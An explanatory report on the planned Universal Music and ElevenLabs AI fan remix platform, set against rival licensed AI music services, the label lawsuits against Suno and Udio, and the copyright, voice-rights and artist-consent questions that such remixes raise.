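# AI Versions of Songs by Artist Consent: The Universal Music and ElevenLabs Fan Platform

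## What Universal Music and ElevenLabs announced, and the deals that came before

Universal Music Group is the world's largest music company. Its record labels control recordings, and its publishing arm manages songwriters' rights. ElevenLabs makes AI software for generating speech, music and other audio. On 10 September 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year licensing agreement. Its first product will be a platform on which fans use AI to make their own versions of existing songs. The platform will use music only from artists who agree to take part, an arrangement the music business calls opt-in.

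Nearly everything public about the platform comes from a single press release, which Universal Music Group (2026) and ElevenLabs each posted in almost the same words. According to the release, fans will work with music from participating artists and songwriters through remixes, mashups, "new track interpretations" and "personalized vocal experiences". The companies have not defined the last two phrases, which, unlike remix and mashup, have no settled meaning in music. A new track interpretation could be anything from a change of tempo to a ballad turned into techno. A personalised vocal experience might put the fan's own voice on a song, or it might have a star's voice sing words that the fan wrote. The second reading is plausible because Udio, a competing service, plans to let users make new songs with the voices of participating artists, but ElevenLabs does not commit to this in the release.

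ElevenLabs will launch the platform, and Universal will provide the music and what ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, called its "rights management expertise". The agreement is ElevenLabs' first with a major label (in practice, Universal, Sony or Warner). It also covers AI audio tools that the companies will develop together for artists and songwriters, and more products for fans at unspecified later dates.

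The new platform will be "distinct and offered separately" from the two music products ElevenLabs already sells. ElevenMusic is an app for generating and editing original songs, in which the user controls the vocals, instruments, style and arrangement. The Music API lets other businesses build ElevenLabs' music models into their own software. The companies gave no reason for the separation. A likely one is that an artist who agrees to fan remixes has not agreed to appear in a general song generator, or in the software of every business that uses the API, and separate products make it easier to respect that limit.

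Two months later, on 19 November 2026, Lubnina (2026) told listeners of Kommersant FM, the radio station of the business daily Kommersant, that fans would be able to use the platform to remix only songs by artists who had consented. In her column, *«Еще недавно это звучало бы безумно»* (roughly, "Not long ago this would have sounded crazy"), she wrote that there were no details yet about the ElevenLabs platform. She also described a subscription service from Udio, where everything users make stays inside it and artists earn money both when a model trains on their music and when a fan makes a track. She introduced these terms with the Russian for "apparently".

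The companies have still to publish:

- the platform's name, its launch date and the countries where it will open;
- its price, or whether fans will pay by subscription at all;
- the names of any participating artists;
- how Universal, the artists and the songwriters will divide the money, beyond a promise of fair compensation;
- whether fans will be able to download what they make or post it elsewhere;
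- whether ElevenLabs will train a model on Universal's recordings, or will only process a song when a fan asks for a new version of it.

The release is also vaguer than Universal's earlier ones about which rights ElevenLabs has licensed. When Universal announced its agreements with Udio and Spotify, it said they covered both recorded music and music publishing. In the ElevenLabs release, the companies mention songwriters several times but don't say that the licence covers publishing. It probably does, since a fan could hardly remix a song without using what the songwriter wrote.

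### Recordings, compositions and the ways to rework them

Recorded music and music publishing are separate businesses because every recorded song involves two pieces of property, the song and the recording. Dolly Parton, for example, wrote "I Will Always Love You" and released her own country recording of it in 1974. Whitney Houston made another recording of it for the 1992 film *The Bodyguard*, and her version is better known.

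The two versions share a composition, which is the melody, harmony and words. A composition belongs to its writers and their publishers, no matter who sings it. A sound recording, also called a master, is one particular performance of the song, and a record label usually controls it. Anyone who wants to use Houston's track therefore has to deal with the owners of her recording and the owners of Parton's song. The music industry calls all of these people and companies rights holders.

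Houston's version is a cover, meaning a new performance of an existing composition. It uses none of Parton's recording.

A remix reworks an existing recording. A producer might take Houston's voice from the 1992 track, speed it up and put a house beat underneath. The listener still hears Houston's original performance, so the remix uses her recording as well as Parton's composition.

A mashup combines parts of two or more songs in a new track. If the producer laid Houston's vocal over the bass line and drums of Queen's "Another One Bites the Dust", the track would use two recordings and two compositions, and the number of rights holders would roughly double. Mashups are therefore by far the hardest of the three to license by ordinary means, and most of those online are unlicensed.

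AI software blurs these categories. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) reports two examples from the Financial Times of what users might do with a similar tool at Spotify. The first was to rework a folk song as a dance track. The result is a remix if the software keeps the singer's recorded voice and changes what surrounds it, but closer to a cover if the software generates every sound afresh from the melody and words. A listener may not be able to tell which happened. The second was to make a version that sounds as if a different artist were covering the song, which brings in the recognisable voice of someone who may have had no part in the recording or the composition.

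### From lawsuits to licences

Two years before the ElevenLabs agreement, the major labels dealt with companies that generate music mainly in court. On 24 June 2024, all three majors sued the two best-known, Suno and Udio, whose services produce a complete song, with vocals, from a short written description. The Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade body, coordinated the two suits, one against Suno in Boston and the other against Uncharted Labs, the company behind Udio, in New York. Record companies had never before sued AI companies over their sound recordings, according to *Record Labels Sue Generative AI Companies for Copyright Infringement*, a notice from Hueston Hennigan, the law firm that represented the labels.

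The labels' central allegation was that Suno and Udio had copied their recordings on a huge scale, without permission or payment, to train AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on a body of recordings until the model can produce new audio. The two companies rely on fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Judges who apply it consider, among other factors, the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original. On 1 August 2024, the companies also argued that the major labels' monopolistic hold on the music industry would defeat the lawsuits, as reported in Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al*.

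The parties' arguments changed after a US court ruled in 2025 that the AI company Anthropic had made fair use of copyrighted books, but that fair use did not excuse downloading vast numbers of them from pirate libraries. How training material was obtained now mattered as much as how the company used it. That September the labels amended their complaint against Udio to allege that it had scraped recordings from YouTube. Udio replied that the law forbids bypassing measures that stop people from viewing or hearing a work, but not bypassing those that only stop people from copying it. In April 2026 a Manhattan judge declined to dismiss the claim, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*.

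By then Universal had left the case. Late on 29 October 2025 it announced that it had settled with Udio, Music Business Worldwide reported in *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Udio paid an undisclosed amount in compensation and took licences for Universal's recordings and compositions. The companies also agreed to build a subscription service together, using a model trained on authorised and licensed music, and Universal Music Group (2025) promised to launch it in 2026. In the meantime, Udio's existing product remained available as a "walled garden", where users can play their tracks but cannot take them elsewhere.

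Warner settled with Udio three weeks later, on 19 November 2025, also for both recordings and publishing. Under the announced plan, users will be able to make remixes, covers and new songs using the voices of singers and the works of songwriters who have opted in, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform*. The same day, Suno, still facing litigation, announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion and had annual revenue of $200 million. Warner settled with Suno on 25 November, and Suno committed to releasing licensed models during 2026.

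Klay Vision, a smaller startup, instead sought licences before it had a product on the market. Universal was already listing Klay among its AI partners in October 2025, and Klay now has licences from all three major labels. None of the other services discussed here has all three. Udio has no licence from Sony, and Suno has none from Sony or Universal.

Spotify had no dispute over training to settle, and it already paid labels and publishers for the songs it streams. In February 2026 its co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told analysts that the technology for fan-made remixes and covers was ready and that only "the absence of a rights framework" was holding it back. Spotify and Universal announced a licensing agreement on 21 May. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal*, it covers recordings and publishing, and the remix and cover tool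 will be a paid add-on to a Premium subscription. Every Spotify user will be able to play the new versions, which gives these tracks a far larger potential audience than Udio can offer. Three more licensors signed over the following months: Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, on 4 August; the music publisher Kobalt on 13 August; and Believe, a distributor that also owns the self-release service TuneCore, on 20 October.

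Suno released its licensed models on 9 September 2026, one day before Universal and ElevenLabs made their announcement. It developed the new version, v6, with Warner, the German music company BMG and Believe. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said that the company had trained v6 from scratch, partly on data licensed from these partners and partly on users' choices between pairs of generated songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). He said that none of the training data came from Universal or Sony. Suno also retired its older models, which were at the centre of the labels' lawsuit. It had agreed to do so in its settlement with Warner, according to Constantin (2026) in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*.

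Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, described such agreements as a way to turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. That description fits Udio and Warner's dealings with Suno, but it fits ElevenLabs less well because Universal's announcement with ElevenLabs includes no settlement. By September 2026, an AI company could seek a licence from Universal without a lawsuit forcing it to, and could point to the Udio and Spotify agreements as models for the terms.

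### The lawsuits that continue

Despite Universal's licensing deals with other AI companies, it and Sony are still suing Suno in Boston. Their original complaint named 560 recordings as examples, because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on. After seeing Suno's training data, the labels asked to add 61,026 more works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August 2026 and suggested a separate, related suit instead. The labels filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), an item on a site that tracks AI copyright cases. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so the longer list raises the theoretical maximum from $84 million to about $9 billion.

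The labels also allege that Suno got many of the recordings by stream-ripping, which means saving YouTube streams as files with tools that defeat the site's protection against downloading. Suno has admitted that it took training audio from YouTube with the downloading program YT-DLP, but it disputes that this was illegal and that the labels can sue over it. In its 20 October answer to the new suit, Suno pleaded fair use and accused the labels of misusing their copyrights (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026).

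Sony Music and UMG object even to v6. Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, reported that the labels accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train the new models on unlicensed music. That contradicts Brody's account, and no court has yet decided who is right.

On 30 October, Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the newer suit until he rules on fair use in the older one, arguing that both involve the same claims, facts and defences. The judge set a new timetable for the older case that day, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Initial expert reports are due on 28 January 2027, and both sides' motions for a decision without a trial are due on 22 June 2027. A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, and the Spotify and Udio services may both be open by then.

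Sony is the only major label still suing Udio in New York. It filed another lawsuit against the company in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). The original case has reached the exchange of evidence. On 1 December a judge ordered Udio to hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The logs are understood to record what users typed and the tracks Udio generated in response, and they could help Sony show how closely the outputs resemble its recordings.

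Suno has also been sued by parties other than the major labels. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, won a copyright case against it in Munich on 31 July 2026, and its Danish and Canadian counterparts have also sued. The publisher Round Hill Music is seeking damages that it says could reach or exceed $1 billion. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists allege in a proposed class action that Suno exploited their names and likenesses without consent. Because that complaint concerns the artists themselves and not their recordings, a licence from a record label would not necessarily resolve it.

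The Boston case also matters to companies that have already settled. The labels argue that the songs these services generate compete with the recordings the services were trained on. If a court accepts this, it would weigh against fair use. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* says that a ruling either way would change both sides' bargaining power in licensing talks. If Suno wins, AI companies will have less reason to pay for training, and the labels will have to accept lower prices when their licences are renewed. If the labels win, unlicensed training will become very expensive and their catalogues will gain value. A fan remix platform is probably less exposed than a general song generator, because its appeal is recognisable songs by artists people already love, and a ruling that a company may train on a recording would not by itself allow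 that company to sell new versions of the song.

### The services side by side

The table compares the ElevenLabs platform with the four services closest to it. Suno differs from the others because its users mainly generate new songs rather than rework existing ones. It is included because it is the only one of the five known to have a new licensed model in public use.

| Service | Main licensors | What users can make | Reported price | State in December 2026 |
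|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs platform (no name yet) | Universal | Remixes, mashups, new track interpretations, personalised vocal experiences | None published | In development, no launch date |
| Spotify covers and remixes tool | Universal, Merlin, Kobalt, Believe | Covers and remixes of songs by participating artists | $4 to $5 a month on top of Premium (not final) | Launch planned for the first quarter of 2027 (not final) |
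| Udio's new platform | Universal, Warner | Remixes, covers and new songs with participating artists' voices | Subscription, no price published | Launch moved from 2026 to 2027 |
| Klay | Universal, Sony, Warner | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Suno v6 | Warner, BMG, Believe | New songs, including music inspired by the licensed work of participating artists | Subscription, current price not confirmed | Open since 9 September 2026 |

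Spotify's figures come from people who spoke to the Financial Times about the company's plans and cautioned that neither the price nor the date was settled. Spotify declined to comment. The same people said the company might unveil the tool around the Grammy Awards on 7 February 2027. The reported price is in line with an earlier plan, described by Bloomberg in February 2025, in which Spotify was considering charging up to $5.99 a month for a package of extras that included an AI remix tool. For now, $4 to $5 is the only price reported for a service of this kind, so it is the best available guide to what ElevenLabs might charge. It is only a loose guide, because Spotify can sell the tool as an extra to its existing subscribers, who numbered 293 million early in 2026, while ElevenLabs will have to persuade fans to come to a new platform.

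Udio's delay shows that announced launch dates can slip. Universal and Warner both said in late 2025 that the new Udio platform would arrive in 2026. In July 2026, Udio was still running its existing service and had hired a contractor to protect the streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). By November, according to Lubnina, Udio was promising 2027. More than a year after a settlement that seemed to clear the way, fans still cannot use the licensed product. Universal and ElevenLabs gave no launch date in September.

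These tools can launch without licenses from every major label. Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October, and Söderström had told investors in August that "we do not need a deal with all the majors" before the tool goes live. He wanted as many artists as possible but did not expect to have all of them. Universal is the only major label on the ElevenLabs platform so far, and the deal does not automatically include its whole catalogue, because each artist can decline. People familiar with Spotify's plans told the Financial Times that Spotify and Universal had been meeting artists one by one, and one of these people said that today's biggest stars were proving harder to sign up than some veteran acts.

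## Whose permission a new version of a song needs

An artist who agrees to fan remixes has given only one of the permissions a remix needs. The record label, the songwriters and their publishers each control something the fan wants to change. If the fan also asks for a different singer's voice, the fan may need that singer's permission too. This section starts with US law because the United States is the largest market for recorded music and most of the lawsuits are in its courts.

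### The right to change a song

Section 106 of American copyright law (Title 17 of the U.S. Code) lists what only a copyright owner may do or authorise. This includes copying a work, performing it in public and preparing "derivative works", which are new works based on an existing one. A film of a novel is a derivative work, and so is a new arrangement of a song. A remix is a derivative work of both the recording and the composition.

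A House of Representatives committee explained in its 1976 report on the law that a new work infringes this right only if it contains some part of the old one. A fan could therefore generate a new song in the general mood of an Adele ballad without needing the right to adapt any of her ballads. A fan who took the melody would need that right, even after changing nearly everything else. The committee added that an adaptation can infringe even if nobody writes it down or records it, as with an improvised performance. An AI remix may therefore need permission even if it plays only once and the fan never saves it.

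Section 106 covers authorising an act as well as doing it, so a platform could not easily argue that only the fan who typed the request is responsible. Owners can also split their rights as finely as they like and license each part separately. Spotify, for example, already had permission to stream Universal's songs but needed a new licence to let subscribers rework them.

Playing a new version to other people is a further use of the song. The committee considered a transmission to subscribers a public performance, even when they listen in different places at different times. By that standard, Spotify's plan to let every user play the fan-made versions clearly involves public performance. A version that only its maker can hear is harder to classify.

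### Sound-alike recordings

The owner of a recording has narrower rights than the owner of a composition. Under section 114(b), in the U.S. Code's *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*, a label controls only new versions that rearrange, remix or otherwise alter the "actual sounds" on its recording. Its rights do not cover a new recording made entirely of other sounds, however closely they imitate the original. The 1976 committee wrote, in a passage that CustomsMobile reprints, that imitation does not infringe even when one performer tries to copy another's performance as exactly as possible.

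A studio singer who imitated every breath of Whitney Houston's recording of "I Will Always Love You" would therefore not need a licence from the recording's owner, but would still need one for the song, which Dolly Parton wrote.

Congress wrote section 114(b) with human imitators in mind, but it may matter more for software that can generate a convincing band and singer in seconds. Suno relied on it in its 2024 reply to the major labels, arguing that its model produces new sounds and does not play back pieces of old ones. But the labels sued mainly over training, where section 114(b) helps much less.

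The word "entirely" limits the rule. An AI version that keeps a single drum loop from the original track no longer consists entirely of other sounds, so it needs the label's permission for that loop. Voice conversion, which makes a sung performance sound like another singer, is a harder case. The software keeps the singer's timing and phrasing from a real recording, but it may synthesise the sound from scratch. A label could describe the result as its own recording, altered in quality, while the AI company could describe it as a new recording that imitates the old one. US courts have not settled which description is right. Either way, the company has to copy the original into its system before converting it, and that copying needs permission or a separate legal defence.

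### The licence for covers

Songwriters have stronger rights than labels against imitation, but they cannot stop people from recording ordinary covers. Section 115 gives anyone a licence to make and distribute a new recording of a song, at a royalty rate set by law, once the song's owners have allowed a first recording to be released. *Mechanical Rights*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter, explains that lawyers call this a compulsory licence because the owners cannot opt out or block anyone who meets its conditions.

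Cover singers may adapt the song to their own style, but under the U.S. Code the arrangement must not "change the basic melody or fundamental character of the work". Congress wanted to give performers some practical freedom without letting them distort or mock the music, according to the committee notes in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. There is no fixed test for when a change goes too far. Moving a folk song to a dance beat while keeping its tune and words would probably be allowed, but rewriting the chorus probably would not.

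In theory, then, an AI platform that generated every sound afresh might offer some covers without asking the songwriters, but the licence fits a fan platform badly. Fans will want to change melodies and lyrics. The licence does not permit reusing an existing recording without its owner's consent, which rules out remixes. It is also meant for people who mainly want to distribute recordings to the public, and a fan who makes a version for private listening is not obviously doing that. Negotiated licences, such as those Spotify signed with Universal and Kobalt, can cover all of these uses, which may be why the services have chosen to negotiate.

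### Why a voice needs separate protection

Copyright protects a recording of someone singing, but not the voice itself. The best-known American case on this began when Ford's advertising agency asked for Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial and her agent refused. The agency, which had already licensed the composition, hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Many listeners thought they were hearing Midler.

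In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that Bette Midler could sue even though nobody had infringed a copyright. It ruled that California law bars a company from deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000. The ruling protects stars from advertisers, but it is less clear how much it helps a little-known singer, or how it applies to a service that sells the imitation itself.

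Tennessee, home of the Nashville music industry, went further with the ELVIS Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024. It protects any voice, real or simulated, that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's, whether or not that person is famous. It also makes companies liable for supplying software whose main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. A record label can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract to it. Artists in many other states still depend on older laws about the commercial use of a person's identity, some of which do not mention voices.

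However, voice rights do not let singers block ordinary remixes. In 2006 the appeals court that had sided with Midler rejected a claim by the singer Debra Laws, whose recorded voice Sony had sampled in a Jennifer Lopez track. Sony had licensed the recording from the company that controlled it, and the court held that federal copyright law barred a separate claim over the voice in it. In the United States, a singer may therefore have no legal way to stop a label that owns her recording from licensing a remix that keeps her real voice, unless her contract gives her one. Universal and ElevenLabs have promised that artists will be able to opt in, which may give them a choice they do not have by law.

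Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, want to pass the NO FAKES Act. The bill would give every individual a federal right to control the use of their voice and likeness in digital replicas, and would hold both makers and distributors of unauthorised replicas liable, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. A version introduced in 2025 excluded remixes authorised by the recording's owner, so it would have left the result in Laws's case largely unchanged. It would, however, have applied to a star's voice singing words the star never sang.

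The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the current bill on 18 June 2026. Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Europe and Russia

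American songwriters who sell their copyrights usually lose control over later adaptations. In most of Europe, authors keep a personal right to object to changes that would damage their honour or reputation, even after they have sold everything else. This moral right of integrity appears in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The U.S. Code (2024) has a section on attribution and integrity, but it protects only visual art such as paintings and sculptures.

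The difference can matter to an American company with European customers. When the US media company Turner had *The Asphalt Jungle* colourised, the heirs of its director, John Huston, sued in France to stop a television channel from showing the colour version. France's highest civil court ruled in their favour in 1991, although Huston had made the black-and-white film in the United States and had no such right there.

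In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that turning a song into a mobile phone ringtone could violate the composer's right of integrity. It also held that composers who had licensed ringtones through GEMA did not have to approve each one separately, as long as the alterations were customary and foreseeable when they granted the rights. Composers could argue that AI remixes fail this test, since someone who signed a standard agreement in 2010 could hardly have foreseen that users would change a song's genre by typing a prompt. Songwriters' explicit agreement would be particularly valuable in Germany for this reason. Performers have a comparable right there, so a singer might object to a degrading remix that her label had approved.

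Russian law gives singers less certainty about their voices. Kommersant FM reported on 4 December 2026 that the blogger Maria Rutkis heard what she believed was her own voice in an advertisement for holidays at Lake Issyk-Kul, reading text she had never recorded. The advertisers told her they had picked a ready-made voice from an online service. Anton Sergo, who runs an internet law firm, said Russia has no simple tool for such cases. Lawyers use article 150 of the Civil Code, a general provision on personal rights, with mixed success. Russian law specifically protects images of a person's face, but a bill to protect voices in the same way failed. Sergo said Rutkis should bring her claim against the company that ordered the advertisement and should not expect a large payment.

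According to the same report, users who want to add a voice to ElevenLabs' catalogue have to pass a check that the voice is theirs. That can stop a stranger from uploading a star's voice, but a fan platform needs a way for stars to let strangers use their voices on agreed terms.

### A ballad in someone else's voice

Suppose Anna, a Universal artist, recorded a ballad she wrote with Carl. Universal publishes Anna's half of the song, and a rival publishes Carl's. A fan asks for a dance version that keeps Anna's piano track but sounds as if Ben, a Sony artist, were singing it. The table shows who would have to agree before a service could safely offer this version in the United States.

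| Who must agree | To what | What is missing if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's label | Reworking her recording | The right to alter the recording's actual sounds (sections 106(2) and 114(b)) |
| Anna's publisher | A dance arrangement of the song | The right to adapt the composition (section 106(2)), for Anna's half |
| Carl's publisher | The same arrangement | The right to adapt the composition, for Carl's half |
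| Anna | Letting fans remake her work | Usually no US copyright, but the consent that an opt-in service promises |
| Ben | An imitation of his voice | His right in his voice under state law |
| Ben's label | Training a voice model on his recordings | The right to copy those recordings (section 106(1)) |

If Ben refused, the fan could still have a dance version with Anna's voice. If Anna's label refused, the service could in theory generate a new piano part without using her recording, although an opt-in service could hardly do this against Anna's wishes. If both publishers refused, the service could not use the song unless the new version fit within the narrow limits of the cover licence.

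Under US law, one co-owner of a song can normally license all of it without asking the others, as long as the licence is not exclusive and the co-owner shares the proceeds. Universal could therefore, in principle, approve the dance version without permission for Carl's half. In practice, publishers usually license only their own shares, and services try to clear every share before they use a song. In many other countries, all the co-owners have to agree. Universal's licence alone may therefore not be enough when a song's writers have different publishers, as they do for much of current pop.

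Ben's label also has more influence than its row shows. If Ben made new recordings to train a voice model, the service would not need to copy any of Sony's. But Sony might still object, because recording contracts usually require an artist to sing for only one label. ElevenLabs has announced no agreement with Sony, so for now its platform is likely to offer, at most, the voices of Universal artists.

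Now suppose the fan wants to make a mashup by adding the chorus of a song by another singer, Dev, who wrote it with a friend who has a different publisher. The service needs four more permissions, from Dev, his label and the two publishers. That raises the total from six to ten, and a single refusal blocks the request. If the service had a 90% chance of getting each permission, independently of the others, it would get all six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and all ten about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

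The real odds should be better than that, because one company often controls several of the rights, and a platform would collect permissions for whole catalogues in advance instead of asking each time a fan has an idea. But a mashup, unlike a remix, also needs each artist to agree to be combined with the other. Dev may be happy for fans to speed up his song but not want it joined to Anna's. The cover licence is unlikely to help, since splicing two songs together probably changes the fundamental character of both.

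### Permission to train

Everything in Anna's example except Ben's voice model concerns outputs, the new audio that the software produces for a fan. Training is a separate use that happens before any fan makes a request, and a company could have permission for one and not the other. It might process Anna's ballad on request with a model that was not trained on Universal's music, or it might train a model on her recordings and use it only to generate unrelated songs. An artist could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second, which is one reason it matters that Universal and ElevenLabs have not said whether their agreement includes training.

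US law has not yet settled whether companies need permission to train AI models on music. Suno has admitted that it trained its models on millions of recordings, PayAuthors reported, so its case now depends largely on whether that training was fair use. According to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (June 2026), a pivotal ruling was expected that summer, but neither the Boston nor the New York court has ruled on the question yet.

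Two June 2025 rulings about books suggest the arguments to come. William Alsup, the federal judge in the Anthropic case, rejected the complaint that AI would flood the market with rival books, comparing it to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Vince Chhabria's reasoning in a case against Meta would help the labels much more. He thought such flooding could often defeat a fair use defence, but ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of flooding.

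A German court has already ruled on AI music. GEMA sued Suno in Munich over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). GEMA alleged that Suno had stored and used the songs in a way that made the results hardly distinguishable from the originals, ntv reported in *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026).

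On 31 July 2026 the court found that Suno had infringed copyright in four ways, which The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) sets out:

- by copying the songs in the United States to train its model;
- by keeping copies of them in Germany inside the model itself;
- by offering that model to the public;
- by producing outputs that reproduced the songs.

The second finding is the most far-reaching. AI companies have long argued that a trained model contains only statistical patterns, not copies. The Munich judges reasoned that if people can get a song back out of a model, the model contains a copy of it. They compared this to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. On that view, a company cannot avoid German law by training its model abroad.

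The court also rejected Suno's defences. European law lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access and the owners have not reserved their rights. The judges found that Suno had no lawful access because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. They applied American law to the copying that took place in the United States, and spent 30 pages on fair use. The German court ruled on whether training on music is fair use before either of the American courts hearing the labels' cases, although its opinion does not bind them.

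The judgment is not final. Suno must pay damages, according to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026), but the amount has not been decided. A similar GEMA victory over OpenAI in November 2025 is also under appeal. That same month, the UK High Court took the opposite view of what a model contains, ruling that Stability AI's image generator did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs. A music company could therefore get different rulings in London and Munich.

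The Munich ruling makes the songwriters' permission more important for the ElevenLabs platform. GEMA's claim concerned compositions, so a licence that covered only recordings would not have protected Suno from it.

### Who owns the fan's version

The US Copyright Office would often not recognize a fan as the owner of a remix they made with AI, even if they spent an evening perfecting it. Its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, concluded that only human authors can have copyright and that typing instructions to current AI systems does not make someone an author. In the Office's view, instructions convey ideas and the system determines how to express them, however many times the user revises the instructions. The Office had earlier refused to register an image by Jason Allen in the form he wanted, although he said he had written at least 624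 prompts to make it.

People can still own what they add themselves. A fan who writes and sings a new verse can own the words and the singing if both remain in the finished track. A sufficiently creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated parts can also qualify for copyright. In early 2025 the Office registered an image that its maker had assembled through dozens of separate AI edits, based on how he had selected and arranged the pieces. A fan who types "make it a dance track" and accepts the first result has made no such contribution.

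The courts have supported the Office on the basic rule. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. The case did not settle how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool.

A further difficulty is that a fan version starts from someone else's work. Copyright in a derivative work covers only the new material, and excludes any part that uses the original unlawfully. A fan who had permission and sang a new verse over Anna's ballad could own the verse but not the ballad. Under the cover licence, even a skilful human arranger gets no copyright in the arrangement unless the song's owner agrees.

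A platform's terms can take away the few rights the law leaves a fan. ElevenLabs has not published its terms, but it could require fans to hand over their rights in any verse they write, or let them keep those rights while forbidding them to use the track elsewhere. A simple remix made only by typing prompts may carry no new copyright, in which case Universal could not own one either. Universal would still control Anna's recording, and anyone who copied the fan's dance version without permission would also be copying her piano.

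## How artists agree, refuse and withdraw

A label or publisher first licenses its catalogue to a fan service, and then each artist decides whether fans may use their songs. Spotify's August 2026 agreement with Merlin, for example, gives artists on the labels that Merlin represents "the option to participate". Merlin's network includes 30,000 labels, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify says it doesn’t need deals with all the majors* (2026), so this one contract could require many thousands of separate decisions by artists.

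Believe and its self-release service TuneCore have split the second step in two. They first ask artists and labels whether they want to be considered for AI programmes in general. Those who say yes receive information about Spotify's tool and decide separately whether to join it, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026). No other company has described its procedure in as much detail, but it is still unclear who decides when a singer and her label disagree.

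Universal has not explained how it will ask its artists for consent, either for Spotify or for ElevenLabs. In June, a presenter on the US radio programme On Point asked Tatiana Cirisano how the Spotify opt-in would work, in a broadcast titled *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*. Cirisano did not know, although she works for Midia Research, a consultancy whose clients include both Spotify and Universal. The one-to-one meetings reported by the Financial Times suggest that at least well-known acts get a conversation and not just a form.

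### Opt-in or opt-out

When Spotify and Universal announced their tool in May 2026, some news outlets described it as opt-in and others as opt-out. The confusion came from the announcement, in which Spotify referred to "participating artists and songwriters" without saying how an artist comes to participate. A subheading in *Spotify and UMG Sign Licensing Deal to Allow for AI-Generated Covers* (Graves, 2026) gave artists "the choice to opt out or participate". Music In Africa's *Spotify, UMG announce AI-powered covers and remix feature* said the tool would use only music from people who had opted in, and PYMNTS's *Spotify Turns AI Fan Covers Into Artist Paychecks* also called participation opt-in.

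Later statements support the opt-in description. In August, Spotify's co-chief executive Alex Norström told analysts that the company wanted artists "to be consenting their work into this catalog". In November, its chief financial officer, Christian Luiga, said that the acts themselves opt in to take part (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an*). The outlets that wrote "opt out" may have meant only that artists could refuse.

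The evidence is thinner for the ElevenLabs platform. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) reported that the platform would draw only on artists who opt in, but the companies never use the term "opt in". Universal Music Group refers to "participating artists" and to a platform built on "artist participation". The platform is still very likely to be opt-in, because Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff in October 2025 that the company would not license any model that used an artist's voice, or made new songs from an artist's existing ones, without the artist's consent.

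The choice between an opt-in and an opt-out matters most for artists who never answer. Suppose a label writes to 1,000 artists about a remix service, and 100 say yes, 200 say no and 700 do not reply. Fans can remix the music of 100 artists under an opt-in and 800 under an opt-out. The default changes the result only for the 700 who did not reply. Some of them will be retired, some will have no manager to deal with the email, and some will be bands that broke up decades ago.

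An opt-out would give a new service a much fuller catalogue on its first day, which is why musicians have fought it. In late 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on any published work whose owner had not objected. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, responded in February 2025 by releasing an album of recordings of empty studios.

### What one yes covers

A singer might enjoy dance remixes of her songs but hate the thought of her voice singing words she never wrote. Cirisano gave the example of a fan rewriting a song by Billie Eilish, who she believed was vegan, to be about loving meat. Cirisano said some artists had already asked for rules that would let fans change their lyrics in one direction but not another.

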